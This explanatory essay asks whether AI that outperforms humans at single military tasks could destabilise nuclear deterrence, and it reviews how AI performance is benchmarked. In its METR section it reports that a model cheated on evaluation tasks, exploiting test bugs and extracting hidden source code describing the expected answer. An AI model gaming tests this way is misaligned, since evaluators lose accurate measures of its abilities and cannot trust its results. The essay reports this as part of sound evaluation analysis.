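# Strategic Instability When AI Surpasses Humans in Specific Domains

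## What it means for AI to surpass humans in one domain, and what strategic stability is

An artificial intelligence (AI) system can do one task better than any human and remain poor at most others. Strategic stability, a concept from Cold War nuclear strategy, is a condition in which no nuclear-armed rival sees an advantage in striking first, even in a crisis. Many authors also require that no rival feels pressure to build up its forces. Scholars of international security now ask whether AI advances in single tasks could undermine strategic stability.

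Suppose a state trains an AI system to find a rival's mobile missile launchers in satellite photographs, and the system is more accurate than the state's best analysts. The rival relies on those launchers to retaliate after a nuclear attack. It may have lost that protection and have reason to fear a surprise strike. Or nothing may change, because the launchers move before anyone can fire at them. The system's advantage over the analysts is not enough to determine whether it makes a surprise strike more likely, and much depends on what "better" and "stable" mean.

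### Superiority at one task

Domain-specific superiority means that an AI system does a defined task better than a stated group of humans under stated conditions, regardless of how well it does other tasks. Any such claim depends on the choice of task, humans, conditions and measure, and changing any one of them can reverse the result.

With the launchers, the task might be to say whether a given photograph contains one, or to find every launcher in a country, which requires someone to decide where the satellites should look. The humans could be recruits with a week's training, veteran analysts, or a team of veterans with radar images and intercepted radio traffic. Researchers call the measured performance of such a group on the task the human baseline. The conditions also matter, because clear peacetime pictures are a much easier test than wartime pictures of vehicles under nets, parked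 among decoys. The measure may be quality, speed, cost or reliability, and the result often depends on which is used. For example, a system may be right more often than an analyst on average and still fail badly on a type of camouflage that no analyst would miss.

AI can surpass humans in one domain without thinking like a person. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, confines his analysis to algorithms that complete a specific task. He distinguishes them from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which he defines as AI that could follow broad instructions and design its own algorithms for new problems. Superintelligence would go further, far exceeding human intelligence in every domain. Domain-specific superiority describes performance, though, so the system itself need not be narrow. For example, a large language model that handles hundreds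 of kinds of work may surpass experts in three of them.

Lonergan (2025), in *Exploring the Implications of Military Artificial Intelligence for Deterrence*, follows Horowitz in comparing AI to electricity, which matters through what it powers. AI is not a weapon in its own right, so anyone claiming superiority has to explain what the system is attached to.

### Deterrence and the ability to strike second

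Deterrence means preventing an action by convincing the other side that it would fail or bring unacceptable losses. A state deters by denial when it persuades a rival that an attack would not work, for instance because air defences would shoot down the bombers. It deters by punishment when it persuades the rival that even a successful attack would bring unbearable losses. In Lonergan's summary, the economist Thomas Schelling held that the deterring state must communicate its threat clearly, know what the adversary values, make the threat credible, and reassure the adversary that it will escape punishment if it complies.

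Nuclear powers deter each other mainly by threatening punishment, since no defence can reliably stop a large nuclear attack. Albert Wohlstetter of the RAND Corporation, a research institute that advised the US Air Force, argued in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* (1958) that an arsenal deters only if enough of it survives an attack to hit back. The ability to retaliate with nuclear weapons after absorbing a nuclear attack is called second-strike capability. Many commentators in the 1950s thought the lack of a reliable defence made deterrence automatic once both sides had the bomb. A journalist had written that ten American bombers would deter a Soviet Union with ten thousand missiles. Wohlstetter put the chance of one of those bombers surviving, even dispersed and in a strong shelter, at about one in a million.

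He listed six hurdles for a retaliatory force. It must operate safely and affordably in peacetime, survive the attack, receive the decision to retaliate, reach enemy territory, get through the defences there, and destroy its targets despite shelters and evacuation. The list is old but still a good way to classify AI systems by the hurdle they affect. Better image analysis threatens the force's survival, a cyber attack on communications threatens the order to retaliate, and better interceptor guidance threatens the missiles on their way in.

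Counterforce attacks target an enemy's nuclear weapons and their command systems rather than its cities. *Strategic Stability*, a collection of essays (Colby and Gerson, 2013), recounts how Schelling called a weapon "good" if it can only hurt people and cannot hit the other side's striking force, and "bad" if it gives an advantage to whoever fires first. By this standard, an AI system that made missiles better at killing civilians would be less destabilizing than one that made them better at hitting silos.

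### Stability, and the argument over what it means

First-strike stability is the part of strategic stability that concerns the pressure to attack first in a crisis. Wohlstetter compared its absence to a gun duel in a Western, where the man who draws first survives and the other dies. In a simplified calculation, let *p* be the probability a leader assigns to an imminent enemy attack, *F* the loss the leader's country would suffer if it struck first, and *S* the loss if it waited and the enemy struck. If waiting causes no loss when no attack comes, striking first looks better once *p* exceeds *F*/*S*.

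When both sides have survivable forces, the attacker suffers almost as much as the victim. If *F* is 90 and *S* is 100 on an arbitrary scale, a leader would have to be more than 90 per cent sure that the enemy was going to attack before launching first. If a new capability allows a first strike to destroy most of the enemy's weapons, so that *F* drops to 20, the leader would only have to be more than 20 per cent sure. The enemy can do the same calculation and has more reason to strike early, which raises *p* in turn. In *The Reciprocal Fear of Surprise Attack*, Schelling (1958) examined whether fear could multiply in this way between two entirely rational players.

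The numbers in such a calculation are leaders' beliefs, which depend on more than weapons. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, points out that emotion, bad advice and misperception also push leaders towards pre-emption, and that Cold War modellers neglected these factors because they could not quantify them. He therefore treats first-strike stability as necessary but not sufficient for crisis stability. A RAND study instead treats first-strike stability as the likelihood that nobody launches a large nuclear attack over a long period, such as the next hundred years.

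Arms-race stability concerns the pressure to expand or change forces in peacetime. Acton attributes this pressure to the same fear of a disarming attack, acting over a longer period. A state with that fear can fire within minutes, disperse its forces within days, move existing weapons within months or build new ones over years. He gives the example of Nikita Khrushchev, who learned in early 1962 that American officials had examined a first-strike plan the previous summer, which seems to have contributed to his decision to send missiles to Cuba.

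A pre-emptive attack forestalls a strike believed to be imminent, while a preventive attack forestalls a future shift in power. American policy in the 1950s distinguished between the two. According to the history in Colby and Gerson, President Eisenhower heard in 1954 of a military study that recommended considering a deliberately provoked war with the Soviet Union, then approved a policy that rejected preventive war. Yet he fully intended to get his bombers into the air on notice of a Soviet attack. Present-day writers are less careful with the terms. Horowitz, for example, refers to a preventive strike and, a few sentences later, to a preemptive one. An AI system already in service may create pressure to pre-empt during a crisis, whereas one that a rival expects to see in five years can only prompt a preventive attack. The usual explanation for preventive attacks is the commitment problem,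 which is that a rising state cannot bind itself not to exploit its strength later.

Strategic stability is easy to confuse with the military balance and with political stability. The military balance is the relative ability of two sides to achieve their aims by force in a particular conflict, and counting weapons is not enough to determine it. Better supply planning for tank divisions, for example, can shift the balance considerably without giving anyone a reason to launch a nuclear weapon. Political stability is the capacity of a state's institutions to settle disputes and transfer power without force or collapse. An AI system that persuades voters better than any human campaigner might damage political stability without making any missile less safe.

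Strategists have never agreed on how much "strategic stability" should cover. Acton reports that Edward Warner, a US representative at arms control talks with Russia, identified three uses of the term. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. A broader one is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states, and the broadest is peaceful and harmonious relations in general. Kurita's *Revisiting Strategic Stability* adopts the narrowest sense. The US-Soviet joint statement of 1990 used roughly the same sense, and PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) identifies that statement as the first use of the term on which Washington and Moscow agreed.

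The term has since taken on other meanings. Russian officials have used it to complain about imbalances in conventional forces. According to Acton, many Chinese writers treat balance and symmetry as part of the concept and doubt that it fits relations with a stronger United States. Views of what counts as stable have also reversed. In 1955 a panel that advised Eisenhower anticipated a time when each side could destroy the other whoever struck first, and called this a period of "instability". Later strategists used the same condition as their model of stability.

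Some critics think the concept of strategic stability is mistaken because states go to war over politics, not over how well their missile silos can withstand an attack. Acton agrees about why states go to war, but replies that relations may collapse for any reason, and when they do, it is better that nobody feels forced to shoot first. His answer seems right, but it makes the concept a narrow one, since two states can be strategically stable and still fight a bloody conventional war.

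Elbridge Colby raises a harder objection in Colby and Gerson. He argues that if no one had any reason to use nuclear weapons first, a state with a strong conventional army could attack with less to fear, and allies who rely on American nuclear protection would be worse off. He would call a situation stable when no party has an incentive to use nuclear weapons except to vindicate vital interests in extreme circumstances. States sometimes want leverage more than stability, and Schelling himself argued for both. The 2026 essay *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* describes a 1961 memo in which he advised President Kennedy to plan nuclear use over Berlin as a form of bargaining, at about the time he was co-writing a book in favour of mutual vulnerability.

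The narrow sense of strategic stability is still the most useful for judging a new technology, because it identifies a specific mechanism, the fear of losing one's forces, and an analyst can check whether the technology creates that fear. Under the broadest sense, almost any invention that bothers a rival would count as destabilising.

### Three cases

Chess engines are the clearest example of domain-specific superiority because the task has fixed rules, the human comparison is the world champion, and match results are unambiguous. They have had no strategic effect, since a chess engine doesn't help anyone find a submarine or jam a launch order, and it gives no rival a reason to fear for its weapons. Horowitz recalls that scholars once thought a machine able to win at chess would be "smart", but reclassified the feat as programming when a machine achieved it. Methods developed for games can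 be applied elsewhere. Horowitz mentions Task Force Ocean, a US Navy research effort that sought to use reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward, which also produced champion Go programs) to outperform humans at tracking tasks. But that is a different system built for a different task, and its strategic effect would have to be shown separately.

The image classifier is the opposite case. Suppose that a hundred launchers are scattered over a continent, which satellites photograph each day in a million frames. Human analysts recognise 95 per cent of the launchers they see, but they can examine only 20,000 frames a day, so on average they find about two. A classifier is less accurate, recognising only 70 per cent of launchers and raising a false alarm on one empty frame in a thousand, but it can examine every frame. It flags about 70 real launchers and roughly 1,000 false alarms.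 The analysts can check these in a small part of the day and confirm 66 or 67 launchers, instead of the two they would find alone.

These figures are invented, and they overstate how well the machine would do because they assume that the launchers do not hide and nobody puts out decoys. An attacker would also still have to destroy the launchers it found. But the direction of the effect is realistic. Horowitz lists persistent drone surveillance of mobile launchers, with algorithms that combine the data almost instantly, among the ways AI could undermine confidence in second-strike forces. That argument depends on coverage and speed, and it holds even if the algorithm is no better than a person at judging a photograph.

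The last case is a system that breaks a rival's military codes far faster than any human team, and that its owner keeps secret. It could be worth several divisions in a war, so it shifts the military balance, but it can't deter a rival that doesn't know it exists. In *Conceal or Reveal?*, Green and Long explain that a state may gain political advantage by revealing a secret capability, but doing so invites countermeasures. If the state conceals it, rivals remain "unaware of, and unimpressed by" the real balance. They find that states are more willing to reveal a capability when they doubt that the adversary can respond effectively. This usually favors concealing a codebreaking system, since the victim can change its codes. A state might be more willing to reveal a system that defeated a whole family of ciphers, because replacing them would take years.

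Secrecy also makes the balance hard for outsiders to judge. Wohlstetter gave the example of the physicist Patrick Blackett, who wrote in 1956 that the public could fairly safely disregard the possibility of a secret device that changed everything. A few pages later, Blackett doubted reports that a hydrogen bomb could fit on an intercontinental missile. The reports were true, which invalidated his calculations about the balance.

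The codebreaker could either reduce or increase stability. Knowing where the rival's forces are and how they receive orders lowers the owner's expected loss from striking first (*F* in the calculation above), and the rival does not know that it is in greater danger. The same intercepts might also show during a crisis that the rival is not preparing an attack, which lowers *p* and gives the owner a reason to wait.

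Surpassing humans is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for strategic effect. The classifier could matter a great deal even while it remains worse than an analyst. The chess engine has no strategic effect, although it beats every human player. The codebreaker's superiority gives its owner a military advantage but no deterrence, and its effect on stability depends on what the owner reads in the messages.

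## The argument that a lead in one domain causes instability

Writers who expect AI to upset relations between states usually mean very general AI. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (Amadori, Behrens et al., 2025) describes a "dominance doctrine", whose supporters expect the first state with superintelligence to gain a decisive strategic advantage, meaning enough superiority to neutralise its rivals' defences easily. A state that expects to lose such a race has a motive to act before it is over. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) includes preventive war among the catastrophic risks of racing, and allows that some more specific capability might also confer a decisive advantage. But it is harder to argue that a lead in a single domain would cause instability, because superiority at one task would have to shift power far enough, and fast enough, to frighten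 a rival.

### Five premises

1. AI surpasses humans at some task D. This is false if skilled people with their usual tools do D just as well under the conditions in which a military would use the system.
2. Performance at D limits what a military can do. A critic can refute this by showing that even perfect performance at D would leave the outcome unchanged, because the real limit is something else, such as the flight time of missiles.
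3. The leading state fields the gain before its rival adapts. This is false if the rival copies the system or finds a countermeasure first, which is more likely when armed forces are slow to adopt new technology.
4. The rival notices the gain or suspects it. This is false if the leading state keeps its secret completely, or if the rival can inspect enough to rule the gain out.
5. A rival that expects to lose ground has reason to strike, sabotage or take risks. This is false if acting would cost the rival more than the lost ground, or if the two states can reach a bargain that both will keep.

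The five premises are not independent, so the chance that they all hold can't be found by multiplying their separate chances, which would give only 33 per cent if each were 80 per cent. Premise 1 is also stricter than it has to be, because AI only needs to do D well and cheaply enough to remove a limit. The image classifier in the previous section was worse than the analysts at judging a photograph but still found far more launchers.

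A rival that wrongly believes the first three premises has the same motive to act as it would if they were true. A failed laboratory project can therefore be as dangerous as a successful one, unless the rival learns of the failure and believes it. *AI and International Security* (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), a paper from the AI company OpenAI, gives a reason why a rival might overestimate a narrow lead. The most advanced models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time, so whoever reaches one threshold first may reach many. A rival that sees one lead could reasonably suspect others.

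### Why a state that is losing ground might fight

War destroys things that the two sides could have shared, so in principle there is always some settlement that both prefer to fighting. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist Explanations for War*, gave two main reasons why rational states sometimes fail to reach such a settlement.

One cause of war is that states have private information about their strength and reasons to misrepresent it. Before the 1904 war between Japan and Russia, Japanese intelligence had a clear understanding of Russian weaknesses in Northeast Asia. Japan's chief of staff put the chance of winning at fifty-fifty if Japan attacked at once. Russian leaders were almost certain that they would win, and they refused any real compromise over Korea and Manchuria. Japan couldn't correct them without revealing how it planned to fight. Premise 4 was false in this case because Russia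 did not notice Japan's gains, which was part of the reason the war happened. A state with a secret codebreaking system could be in the same position as Japan.

Fearon's other answer is the commitment problem, which is the main support for premise 5. Suppose two states divide a benefit worth 1 in each period, such as the income from a disputed region. One state is declining. If it goes to war now, it wins with chance *p*, and the winner keeps the whole benefit for good. If it waits until next period, its chance drops to *q*. War costs it *c*, expressed as a share of the benefit in every period, and it values each period's benefit at a fraction *d* of the one before. (In the previous section, *p* was the probability of an enemy attack. Here it is the chance of winning.)

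War now is worth *p* − *c* to the declining state. To keep the peace, the most the rising state can do is hand over the whole benefit this period, which is worth 1 − *d* on this scale. From next period the rising state will be stronger, and it will offer only just enough to prevent a war, which is *q* − *c*, or nothing if that is below zero. The declining state therefore fights now if

*p* − *c* > (1 − *d*) + *d* × max(*q* − *c*, 0)

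The rising state would promise more than this to avoid a war, but it can't bind itself to keep the promise once it is strong, and no higher authority exists to enforce it. The following cases all use *p* = 0.6 and *d* = 0.9.

| Case | Value of war now | Value of waiting | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudden fall to *q* = 0.3, war cost 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.28 | War |
| Fall of 0.03 each period, war cost 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.523 | Peace |
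| Sudden fall to *q* = 0.3, war cost 0.6 | 0 | 0.1 | Peace |

Ten falls of 0.03 add up to the same loss as the sudden fall, but the declining state never does better by fighting during them. With these numbers, fighting becomes the better choice only when the fall in one period exceeds about 0.056.

Moderate war costs do little to keep the peace. A higher cost makes fighting worse for the declining state, but it also makes waiting worse, because the rising state will later exploit its rival's fear of war. After a sudden fall to 0.3, the declining state still fights when war costs 0.4 and stops only when the cost exceeds 0.5. Assured nuclear retaliation would be a cost of that size. In the last row of the table, war is worth nothing to the declining state, so it accepts even a very bad peace.

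Fearon emphasises that the declining state in this model fights because it fears the peace it will have to accept later, not because it expects an attack. He gives the example of the 1991 war over Kuwait. If Iraq had gone on to conquer Saudi Arabia, it would still not have invaded the United States, which relied on oil, but it would have gained great bargaining power over it. Similarly, a state with a large lead in AI could provoke a preventive attack without planning to use force.

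Powell (2006) generalized this in *War as a Commitment Problem*. Bargaining breaks down when the shift in power within one period is larger than the bargaining surplus, which is what remains after each side gets as much as it could secure by fighting. In his version, the declining state makes the offers and keeps what both sides save by avoiding war, so it takes a larger shift to start one. If war destroys a fifth of the benefit and both states are patient, the rising state's chance of winning has to jump by more than 0.25 to cause war, and if war would destroy half or more, no shift is large enough.

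These results depend on strong assumptions. Each state is a single, risk-neutral decision-maker that knows *p* and *q* exactly. War settles the matter permanently. The declining state can only fight or accept, so the model leaves out sabotage, which might be much less damaging than war. The rising state also cannot give away part of its new strength. Fearon notes that it would have an incentive to do so if it could transfer power reliably, and he interprets the old European practice of "compensation" for territorial gains as such a transfer. Copying an AI model is easier than handing over a province, but the recipient could never be sure that it had received the best version.

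The assumption that both sides know *q* fits AI worst, because nobody can predict how a new system will change the chance of winning a war. Pruet and colleagues argue that a state is less likely to act early if it believes it has time to respond, while uncertainty about an opponent's imminent advantage makes preventive war attractive. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies both of Fearon's explanations to a race for superintelligence and gives more weight to the commitment problem. It calls the danger pre-emptive war, but a war to stop a rival from finishing its system would be preventive in the sense used here.

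The historical evidence for premise 5 is mixed. Fearon cites the historian A. J. P. Taylor's judgement that every war between the great powers from 1848 to 1918 began as a preventive war. Fearon's and Powell's models also imply that rising states should keep the peace and wait, but Germany and Japan were rising when they went to war in the Second World War, as Monteiro and Debs (2018) point out in *An Economic Theory of War*. *War Is in the Error Term* objects more broadly that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that even when they hold, whether a particular war breaks out is partly a matter of chance. Premise 5 is best read as a claim about motives, since a state with a motive to fight may well not fight.

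### The fear of being struck first

In a crisis, a state may fear an attack within hours, which is a different problem from losing ground over several years. Schelling's "reciprocal fear of surprise attack" describes how each side's fear can increase the other's. Suppose each of two leaders would strike first if the risk of being attacked rose above 20 per cent. Each sees a 10 per cent chance that the other is an aggressor who will attack regardless, which is not enough to make either strike. But each also sees a 12 per cent chance that the other is nervous enough to strike at a 10 per cent risk. The total risk is then 22 per cent, so both have reason to strike, even if both are ordinary leaders who wanted peace.

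Theorists disagree about whether this can happen between rational opponents. According to Fearon, Powell argued in 1989 that it cannot. Fearon thinks it far-fetched that two states would fail to coordinate on peace if each wanted to attack only when it expected the other to. In the example, the fear starts with the possibility that a leader is an aggressor. If each leader knew that the other was neither an aggressor nor unusually nervous, there would be no initial fear to multiply.

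Talking is less helpful when each side would gain from a surprise attack. In Fearon's version of the gun duel, both gunslingers prefer peace to a gunfight, but each would most like to shoot the other in the back. Suppose two states are dividing a benefit worth 1. Each has a 0.7 chance of winning all of it if it attacks first and a 0.3 chance if it is attacked, and each loses 0.1 from the fighting, whoever wins. Each state then expects 0.6 from attacking first and won't accept less to keep the peace, but the two shares would add up to 1.2. In general, no peaceful division is stable when the advantage of attacking first, measured as the difference between those two chances of winning, exceeds the two sides' combined losses from fighting.

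Powell showed that this is another form of the same commitment problem. A state that keeps negotiating gives its opponent the chance to strike first, which suddenly shifts power to the opponent. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007) likewise describe a choice between striking now and letting the advantage pass to the other side.

Fearon doubts that first-strike advantages often cause war on their own. European leaders held extreme views about the value of attacking first in July 1914, but even they did not reason that war was unavoidable whatever the diplomats agreed. He finds this unsurprising, since they had lived at peace with the same military technology until then. He thinks such advantages more plausibly make other disputes harder to resolve by leaving fewer workable settlements. His argument is less reassuring for a new AI system, because leaders would have no experience of living with a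 large first-strike advantage if the system created one within a year.

### Automated research and the speed of the shift

Pruet and colleagues apply similar reasoning to a nation that leads in AI and one that is permanently behind. The weaker nation can try to cripple the leader's AI programme or wait. It has little motive to attack if the benefits of AI arrive gradually, but a much stronger one if they arrive abruptly and are decisive. They also identify an intermediate case, "spiky AI", which has extraordinary abilities in narrow areas such as cybersecurity, but they do not work out how the weaker nation would respond. By the logic of the commitment problem, its response depends on whether the spike changes the chance of winning by more than the tipping point in one period. A narrow ability could change it that much only if the task had been a serious limit on military power.

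Steady technical progress can also produce a sudden jump in capability. Pruet and colleagues give the example of military planning, where a trap is a move that looks attractive and goes wrong only several decisions later. A side that can reliably think only five decisions ahead will not see a trap that closes on the seventh. An opponent whose AI improves from thinking six decisions ahead to eight can suddenly start setting such traps.

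Powell considers a comparable jump in territorial bargaining, where one more concession hands over a mountain pass. In Fearon's earlier model, a jump of any size could cause war between patient states. Powell found that this was because the losses from war became negligible to them. When war destroys a fixed share of the benefit, a jump must be large, not just abrupt, to cause war.

The main reason to expect large and rapid shifts is that AI might automate research. AI research is a single domain, but superiority in it could lead to superiority in many others. In the dominance doctrine that Amadori and colleagues describe, AI systems eventually do most of the work of improving AI, so the number of capable human researchers no longer limits progress. The leader's systems then improve faster than anyone else's, and a small lead grows until nobody can catch up. The leader uses this advantage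 to develop weapons and defences, possibly including cyber weapons that disable a rival's ability to retaliate.

Pruet and colleagues illustrate the military consequences with a hypothetical case. Suppose that by 2030 AI makes undersea sensing technology advance ten times as fast as before. By 2040, the field would have made a century's worth of progress. The US Navy plans to build twelve Columbia-class submarines to carry nuclear missiles. Before the last of them first deployed, sensing technology would already be fifty years beyond the level otherwise expected at the end of that submarine's service life. (Whether better sensors would actually expose submarines is a separate question.)

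In the commitment model, a tenfold acceleration could turn a fall of 0.03 a year into a fall of 0.3, which changes the outcome in the table from peace to war. But this assumes that military power keeps pace with science and that only one side speeds up. If both states accelerated equally, the balance between them might hardly change, even though science would move much faster. The submarine example also depends mostly on the factor of ten. With a factor of two, sensing in 2040 would be at the level planners had expected for 2050, which is well within the submarines' working lives.

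Generous, Cook and Pruet (2025), in *Preserving Security in a World with Powerful AI*, a paper written at Los Alamos National Laboratory, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, offer historical evidence that AI can compress research. They ask what an analyst in 2010 or 2015 would have predicted from the rate of progress at that time:

- Accuracy in predicting the most complex protein structures rose from about 14 per cent in 1994 to 32 per cent in 2016. At that pace, researchers would have reached the accuracy of the AI system AlphaFold in the 2070s.
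- FourCastNet, an AI weather model, reportedly runs 45,000 times faster than traditional simulation. Faster hardware alone would not have delivered that gain until 2045.
- An AI system found nearly 400,000 new stable inorganic compounds. At the earlier rate of about 2,500 a year, this would have taken well over a century.

These results are impressive, but they are hand-picked and don't show how fast science as a whole is moving. Each is also only one step in research. A new compound, for example, still has to be turned into armour or a stealth coating that someone can manufacture.

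Generous and colleagues also make an economic argument about problems whose answers are cheap to check. They estimate that half a dozen mathematicians might cost about a million dollars to produce one promising idea for breaking a code. AI systems could generate and test a thousand new algorithms in a few minutes for a few hundred dollars. At 300 dollars per thousand, each attempt costs 30 cents and would be worth making even if its odds of success were around a three-millionth of the human team's. This makes a surprise breakthrough in codebreaking more plausible, provided that the attempts are really different from one another, since variations on an idea that cannot work will all fail.

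They conclude that defence planning depends on a country's weapons programmes keeping pace with the science available to its enemies, and that AI will stop them from keeping pace. Even modest changes to a nuclear warhead typically take a decade. But the attacker's programmes can be slow too. A breakthrough in sensing doesn't help anyone find a submarine until someone has built the sensors and put them in the sea, and the other side can use that time to adapt. Faster science supports premise 3 most strongly when the gain is mainly in software, as with codebreaking.

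The two papers are not independent, since Jason Pruet is an author of both. The Los Alamos paper also recommends a large new computing facility for laboratories like Los Alamos. It acknowledges that, to its authors' knowledge, AI had not yet produced a breakthrough that could undermine American military superiority, but warns that another country would keep such a discovery secret. Pruet and colleagues think the case that AI will substantially advance science is getting stronger, but they acknowledged in February 2026 that very few measurements of its effect existed. They cite Microsoft's stated goal of fitting 250 years of progress in chemistry and materials into 25. They contrast it with a warning from the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan that AI might slow science down if better predictions from flawed theories led researchers to keep those theories for longer.

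An acceleration far short of tenfold could still matter under the harsher version of the model. If progress doubled in speed, a fall of 0.03 a year would become 0.06, slightly above the tipping point of 0.056. This would still be far below the jump of 0.25 that Powell's version requires when war destroys a fifth of the benefit.

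## How AI performance is compared with that of humans

Researchers test the first premise, that AI surpasses humans at some task, using methods that range from written exams to records of real work. The more realistic methods cost more and take longer, so researchers use them less often, and developers have often replaced the tested models by the time the results appear.

### Written questions

A benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the answers. The simplest kind is an exam that both people and models take. The *Virology Capabilities Test* (Götting and colleagues, 2025), for example, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories, such as working out why an experiment failed. Expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1 per cent on questions that matched their specialities. OpenAI's model o3 scored 43.8 per cent and outperformed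 94 per cent of the experts.

The model clearly did better than the virologists on the exam. But virologists who answer fewer than a quarter of the questions correctly still run working laboratories, so the exam must leave out much of what makes them good at their jobs. In the laboratory, they can repeat a step, ask a colleague or notice that a sample looks wrong.

Some benchmarks have headline scores with no human comparison. *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026) reports that the best model scores 12 per cent on its tasks from 11 fields, including cybersecurity, chip design and biology. That score is useful for ranking models, but specialists might score 5 or 90 per cent on the same tasks.

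Another problem is contamination, which occurs when a model's training data include the test questions or close copies of them, so that the model can recall an answer that a person would have to work out. Test designers can keep their questions secret, but then outsiders cannot check their quality. Secrecy also does not stop a developer from training on similar material. The forum post *How to game the METR plot* points out that published descriptions of the tasks in one well-known benchmark would make this easy.

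### Timed tasks

That benchmark comes from METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that evaluates AI models. METR measures the difficulty of a task by how long a skilled person takes to do it. Most of its tasks are in software. Models attempt tasks of many lengths, and METR fits a curve to each model's results to estimate how its success rate falls as tasks get longer. The length at which the curve crosses 50% is the model's 50% time horizon. A horizon of 12 hours refers to human working time, and the model may finish such a task much faster.

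In a simple version of the curve, a model with horizon *h* succeeds at a task of length *t* with probability *h*/(*h* + *t*). If *h* is 12 hours, the model succeeds 50 per cent of the time on 12-hour tasks, 80 per cent on 3-hour tasks and 99 per cent on tasks of about 7 minutes. METR's real curves fall at different rates for different models, and no such curve is reliable at the extremes, but a high success rate always requires much shorter tasks. Witkin notes in *Against the METR graph* that METR's 80 per cent horizons are much shorter than its 50 per cent horizons but have grown at a similar rate.

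The right threshold depends on how much harm a failure does. A codebreaking program can be very valuable even if it fails 99 times in 100, because its attempts are easy to make and check. A program that decides whether a radar signal is an incoming missile would be useless if it were right only 80 per cent of the time.

In January, METR (2026) reported that it had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks in its suite that take people eight hours or more, and had estimated the rest. Witkin objects that METR timed few people and that they were unrepresentative, since most were peers of its researchers. If all the human times were double their true values, every model's time horizon would be doubled too, but the growth rate would be unaffected. An error that increased with task length would also distort the growth rate.

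METR's original data showed the longest horizon doubling about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, found that these doublings were not equal steps. He recalculated the horizons from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time humans take. Tasks that take humans 30 minutes were barely harder for the AI systems than tasks that take 2 minutes. A jump in horizon from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than one from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold.

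Estimates also become less precise as models improve. METR needs tasks that a model fails as well as tasks that it solves, and the best models solve some of the hardest in the suite. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. METR's estimate was 12 hours, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. The estimate was twice that for the previous leader, but Lee points out that the apparent acceleration might be a statistical artefact.

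OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol presented METR with a different problem, because it cheated more often than any public model that METR had tested with the same standard software. METR counts it as cheating when a model exploits a bug in the test or uses a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, for example, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In June, METR (2026) calculated the model's 50% horizon in three ways:

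| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count them as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard them | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count them as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the suite's reliable range |

The middle estimate is so uncertain because discarding the attempts left no data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. METR's standard method gives the first figure, but METR does not consider any of the three robust. How best to treat the attempts also depends on the job the model would do. Breaking into the scoring system is poor evidence that a model can write good logistics software, but it closely resembles the work of a unit that attacks computer networks.

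In METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) warn that these capabilities "are getting harder to measure". The update includes longer and more open-ended tasks. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, some abilities are still improving exponentially. But when METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, its staff found none of them useful. The models also did worse than humans at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of coding problems because a computer can check the answers, but judgement is much harder to check this way.

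### How much ten attempts can prove

Suppose an AI system succeeds in 6 attempts out of 10. The observed rate is 60 per cent, but a system with a quite different true rate could easily have produced the same result. The Wilson method finds the range of plausible rates. For *n* attempts and an observed rate *r*, it keeps every true rate *p* that satisfies

|*r* − *p*| ≤ 1.96 × √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

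The square root is the typical size of the chance error if *p* is the true rate, and the factor 1.96 gives a 95 per cent interval. With 6 successes in 10, the interval runs from about 31 to 83 per cent. If human experts succeed half the time, the system might be much better or clearly worse than they are. With 60 successes in 100, the interval narrows to between 50 and 69 per cent.

A perfect record over a few attempts is weak evidence of high reliability. Ten successes in ten attempts are compatible with a true success rate of 72 per cent. A commander who wanted a lower limit of 99 per cent would need about 380 successes without a failure.

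The calculation also assumes that the attempts are independent and resemble the work that the system will eventually do. Repeating one task ten times does not show how the system would perform on ten different tasks. METR (2026) had access to Claude Opus 5.5 for ten business days before its September release and tested it on five tasks, so it called the evaluation preliminary. *How to game the METR plot* discusses a similar weakness in METR's older suite, which had only six samples in the two-to-four-hour range, most of them cybersecurity contests. A model that was bad at those contests would have looked bad at long tasks in general, and its developer could have raised its score by training it on cybersecurity contests.

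### Simulated environments and the software around the model

In a simulated environment, a model takes actions and has to deal with the consequences. One example is the cyber range, a mock computer network for practising attacks, which has direct military relevance. ARC-AGI-3, another simulated environment, is a benchmark of unfamiliar puzzle games without instructions, so the player has to work out the rules and the goal by experimenting.

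To play such a game, a model needs a harness, the software that passes it information, carries out its actions and determines what it remembers. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, a report from the organisation behind the benchmark, gives the model's best score as 62.7 per cent with one harness and 99.9 per cent with another. In the standard harness, the model keeps only the notes it selects to carry forward. The other harness uses features that OpenAI designed for its models. It preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compresses long histories instead of losing them.

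The harness made more difference than the amount of reasoning. TNW's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent in OpenAI's preferred harness with its reasoning effort set to "none", 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort in the standard harness. The 99.9 per cent run was also cheaper, at about $19,000 against $26,000.

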